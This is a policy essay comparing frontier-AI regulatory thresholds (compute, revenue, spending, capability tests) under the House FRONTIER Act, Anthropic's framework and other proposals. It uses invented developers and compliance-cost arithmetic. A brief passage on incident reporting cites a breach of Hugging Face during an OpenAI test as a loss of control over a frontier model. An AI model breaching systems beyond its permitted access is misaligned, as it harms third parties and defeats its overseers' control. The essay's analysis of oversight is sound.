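The main bill in the House of Representatives puts the line at 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated a discussion draft for months. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for backing it. They introduced a revised version in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sorts developers into three classes:

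| Class | Compute | Revenue over the past three years | Spending on AI development over the past three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. For very large developers, a licensed organization also assesses whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. The duties increase in steps, but above the compute threshold those steps depend on money and are a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

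The House bill covers a developer only if it meets both financial conditions, while Anthropic's framework requires only one of them. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion of investors' money on a model above the line but had no sales would not need a safety framework under the bill. Anthropic's framework would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year. Nvidia exploited the same weakness in the 2022 export rule, which also applied only when two conditions were both met.

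The House bill also lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must choose the levels that best cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, and must take better algorithms into account. But better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which would take a new act of Congress. Raising it addresses Sacks's worry that an outdated number will catch ordinary companies, but makes the law more likely to miss developers who pose catastrophic risk.

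The House bill is stricter than Anthropic's framework on incidents. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would apparently have qualified if the models were above 10^26. Anthropic's June framework, which predates the breach, keeps California's condition that loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. The House bill would therefore count more kinds of incidents, though it would cover fewer models because its compute threshold is higher. Combining its definition with Anthropic's lower threshold would have been most likely to lead to a report of the breach.

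Neither text is final. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is a statement of the position of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. On November 19 Trahan released a revised version that also covers risks from AI systems that improve themselves and makes the federal rules a floor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on another bill, which sources described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in a newsletter on AI, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

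### Sorting by company or by capability

A law could drop the compute line and regulate companies instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Their best argument is that much of the danger comes from how a company secures, tests and internally uses its models. The Hugging Face breach supports this argument because it came largely from how OpenAI ran a test. A developer also could not escape regulation by distilling a large model into a small one, and a company is harder to split into exempt pieces than a training run. Its spending already appears in accounts that auditors check.

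The main objection is that spending is an even looser measure of danger than compute. A company can spend $1 billion a year on systems that recommend films, and an efficient competitor can build something hazardous for a small fraction of that. Spending also includes salaries, which vary a lot between countries and have no clear connection to risk. Anthropic's combination of compute and size excludes the film company, as long as it trains nothing above 10^25 operations, but it also excludes the efficient competitor.

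Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The law firm King & Spalding explains that the bill would cover models based on their capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold. The government would get access to test these models, but it could not stop a release or order a developer to fix problems found in testing. Under a current White House order, companies may volunteer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

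A capability rule tracks danger most closely, and it would treat two equally capable models alike even if one took ten times as much compute to train. But finding out whether the rule applies requires testing the model, which is impossible before training, and the record of the German banks suggests that a developer's own tests are not enough.

Both Anthropic and the House bill try to address this through outsiders. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that developers cannot choose a lenient one. Under the House bill, an organization can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Like an insurer, the organization therefore has something to lose if it gives false reassurance. The threat of losing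 a license is a weaker deterrent when the risk is a catastrophe, because a careless evaluator could work for years before one happened.

### Four invented developers

Applying the rules to the same developers shows most clearly how they differ. Each of these four hypothetical companies has one general-purpose model and has had steady yearly revenue and spending for three years.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | AI revenue a year | AI research spending a year | Hazardous model? |
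|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 6 × 10^25 | $8 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
| Online retailer | 2 × 10^26 | $700 million | $2 billion | No |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $150 million | No |
| Small lab | 4 × 10^24 | $2 million | $40 million | Yes |

The leading lab trains efficiently. The retailer used a lot of compute on a model that mostly answers product questions. The small lab learned from stronger models and used about as much compute as DeepSeek did for R1.

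| Rule | Leading lab (hazardous) | Retailer (harmless) | Start-up (harmless) | Small lab (hazardous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Compute above 10^27 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
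| Capability evaluation of every model, without errors | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

The House bill covers only the harmless retailer, and SB 53, with its own revenue test, would do the same. This is an unlucky case, chosen to show how the rules differ. A leading lab with one model at 1.2 × 10^26 would fall under both laws. But McCandlish's statement suggests that a lab could realistically have strong models below 10^26.

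The start-up is the kind of company Sacks worries about. A 10^25-operation threshold with no other condition would cover it, but Anthropic's size condition exempts it. Anthropic's rule and the spending rule give the same results here, but only the spending rule would cover a company that spent $3 billion a year on many models of 5 × 10^24 operations each.

Only the capability evaluation gets all four right, because the example assumes the evaluation is error-free and somebody tests the small lab. In reality there may be thousands of small labs, and testing them all could cost more than it is worth.

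### What compliance costs

Sacks is right that a fixed cost is a greater burden on a small firm. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year, an invented figure covering staff, evaluators and reports. Under a bare 10^25 line, the start-up would spend a quarter of its revenue on them and the leading lab about 0.06%, making the start-up's burden 400 times as large relative to revenue.

The size condition removes most of that difference. Spending $5 million on compliance would take 1% of AI revenue at the smallest company that Anthropic's revenue test could cover, and 0.5% of the research budget at the smallest that the spending test could cover. The House bill's second class includes companies averaging as little as about $17 million a year in revenue, and $5 million would be 30% of that revenue. But those companies must also average at least $333 million a year in AI spending, so the same $5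 million would be at most 1.5% of their AI spending, which they can afford as long as their investors keep funding them.

These percentages depend on the $5 million figure. Documents and outside reviews might cost about that much. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service could cost far more, and Anthropic's framework requires security robust to both external and insider threats. If the total were $50 million, the smallest company covered by the revenue test would spend 10% of its AI revenue, which could wipe out its profit. Anthropic's $500 million line is easy to defend if compliance costs $5 million but questionable if it costs $50 million.

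The size condition also creates a notch. If a company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $25 million in extra revenue to pay for $5 million in duties. A company that expected AI revenue between $500 million and $525 million would therefore do better to stay just under $500 million. It might do this through accounting, because Anthropic's test counts only revenue derived from AI, and nobody can say exactly how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI. SB 53 and the House bill avoid this problem by counting gross revenue.

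### Who should carry the burden

The retailer in the example can fairly complain that it spends $5 million a year, about 0.7% of its AI revenue, because other companies' large models are dangerous. The best reply is that nobody knew its model was harmless until someone had examined it, and that a company able to spend $2 billion a year on AI research can pay for one examination. This reply is a much stronger justification for tests in the first year than in the tenth.

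The start-up's exemption is also easy to justify, since its model is harmless and the duties would badly hurt the company. But the same rule exempts the small lab, and if that lab's model is as dangerous as the leading lab's, the leading lab could reasonably object.

The public has a stronger objection. Suppose the small lab's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and nearly all of it falls on other people, because the lab would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. The lab's lack of money is a reason for someone else to pay for the examination, since it doesn't make the model safer. If an examination costs $1 million, as in the earlier example with 100 models, a government that paid for it would save the public more than it spent if the examination averted more than a tenth of one year's expected harm.

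Anthropic's framework already contains most of what this would require. It recommends government or pooled funding for evaluators, to keep them independent of the companies they examine, and an agency that can eventually do evaluations itself. Either the evaluators or the agency could examine small developers' models without charging them. The framework's second half proposes defenses against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", which would help against models that no rule covered.

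The consequences of missing a dangerous model also depend on whether states can act. If a federal law set a line at 10^26 and barred states from setting their own, a dangerous model below that line would go uncovered in all fifty states. Anthropic opposes barring state rules unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own framework, and would limit the bar to the functions that the federal law takes over. A federal floor, as in Trahan's November revision, would let states keep lower lines.

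### When an incumbent writes the rule

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is about why Anthropic wants a federal law. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, similarly argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at its current pace. Amodei's reply, in an August exchange reported by Fortune (2026), was that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down, which describes his critics but doesn't address their claims about Anthropic's motives.

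The text of the proposal is better evidence than either side's account of motives. Anthropic's framework exempts start-ups and covers models that a threshold of 10^26 would miss, many of them its own. A company that wanted to crush start-ups with compliance costs would presumably not exempt them, and would prefer a rule that left out its own efficient models.

But an incumbent could benefit in other ways. The framework would require safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. Anthropic already produces similar documents, so it would have little extra work to do, while a mid-sized rival that had just passed $500 million in revenue would have to set up the whole process. Covered developers would also have to share information about "distillation attacks", in which others copy a model's abilities from its outputs. This sharing has a safety purpose, since a copy may lack the original's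 safeguards, but it would also protect the companies whose models are worth copying.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has drafted a proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed it eight days after publication and found that it specified the preemption of state law far more fully than its threshold definitions or methods of measurement. A vague threshold can help an incumbent as much as a precise one if the incumbent's experts advise the agency on how to fill it in. Companies and investors on both sides are also spending heavily on elections. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a group that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026.

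Legislators will probably have to rely on developers for some of the facts, because only developers know how much compute their models took. Legislators can reduce the risk of capture by asking every large developer for the same figures. If McCandlish can disclose roughly where Anthropic's models fall, other companies can tell Congress where theirs do, in confidence if necessary. These figures would also settle most of the disagreement over 10^27.

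### What rebuttal and graduated duties would fix

A right to rebut, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would let the retailer show that its model is harmless and stop paying to comply. Anthropic's framework has no such procedure for individual developers. But it requires a new system card only when a model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has weaker safeguards, so a developer whose models hardly change would have less to do.

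Rebuttal is less useful to small firms because producing the evidence is a fixed cost. If proving a model harmless costs $1 million in testing, the retailer recovers the money within a few months. Under a 10^25 line with no other condition, the start-up would have to spend 5% of a year's revenue to win the same exemption. Without a size condition or free testing, a right to rebut would mostly help companies that can afford good lawyers and evaluators.

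Graduated duties would suit the start-up better. Every developer above 10^25 could be required to tell the government about its model and estimate its compute, at a cost of perhaps $50,000, or 0.25% of the start-up's revenue. Models would then be tested, with large developers paying for their own tests and the government paying for small developers'. Only models found hazardous in testing would need the expensive safeguards. The start-up would never have to add them, and the retailer would have no further duties after testing. Sacks's objection to a low line would be much weaker, because crossing it would cost so little.

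The House bill instead graduates its duties by company size. A start-up with a hazardous model trained with more than 10^26 operations would stay on the lowest step of duties until it grew, even though the model might already be as dangerous at release as it would ever be.

Neither remedy reaches the small lab, which is below every compute line in the dispute. To cover it, a regulator would need the power to designate individual models, which the EU has, and a way to find them, such as tips from researchers or tests of a random sample. If Anthropic's rule included both this power and a right to rebut, it would cover the leading lab and the small lab and release the retailer, provided the regulator found the small lab in time. Testing every model would give the same result but cost much more.
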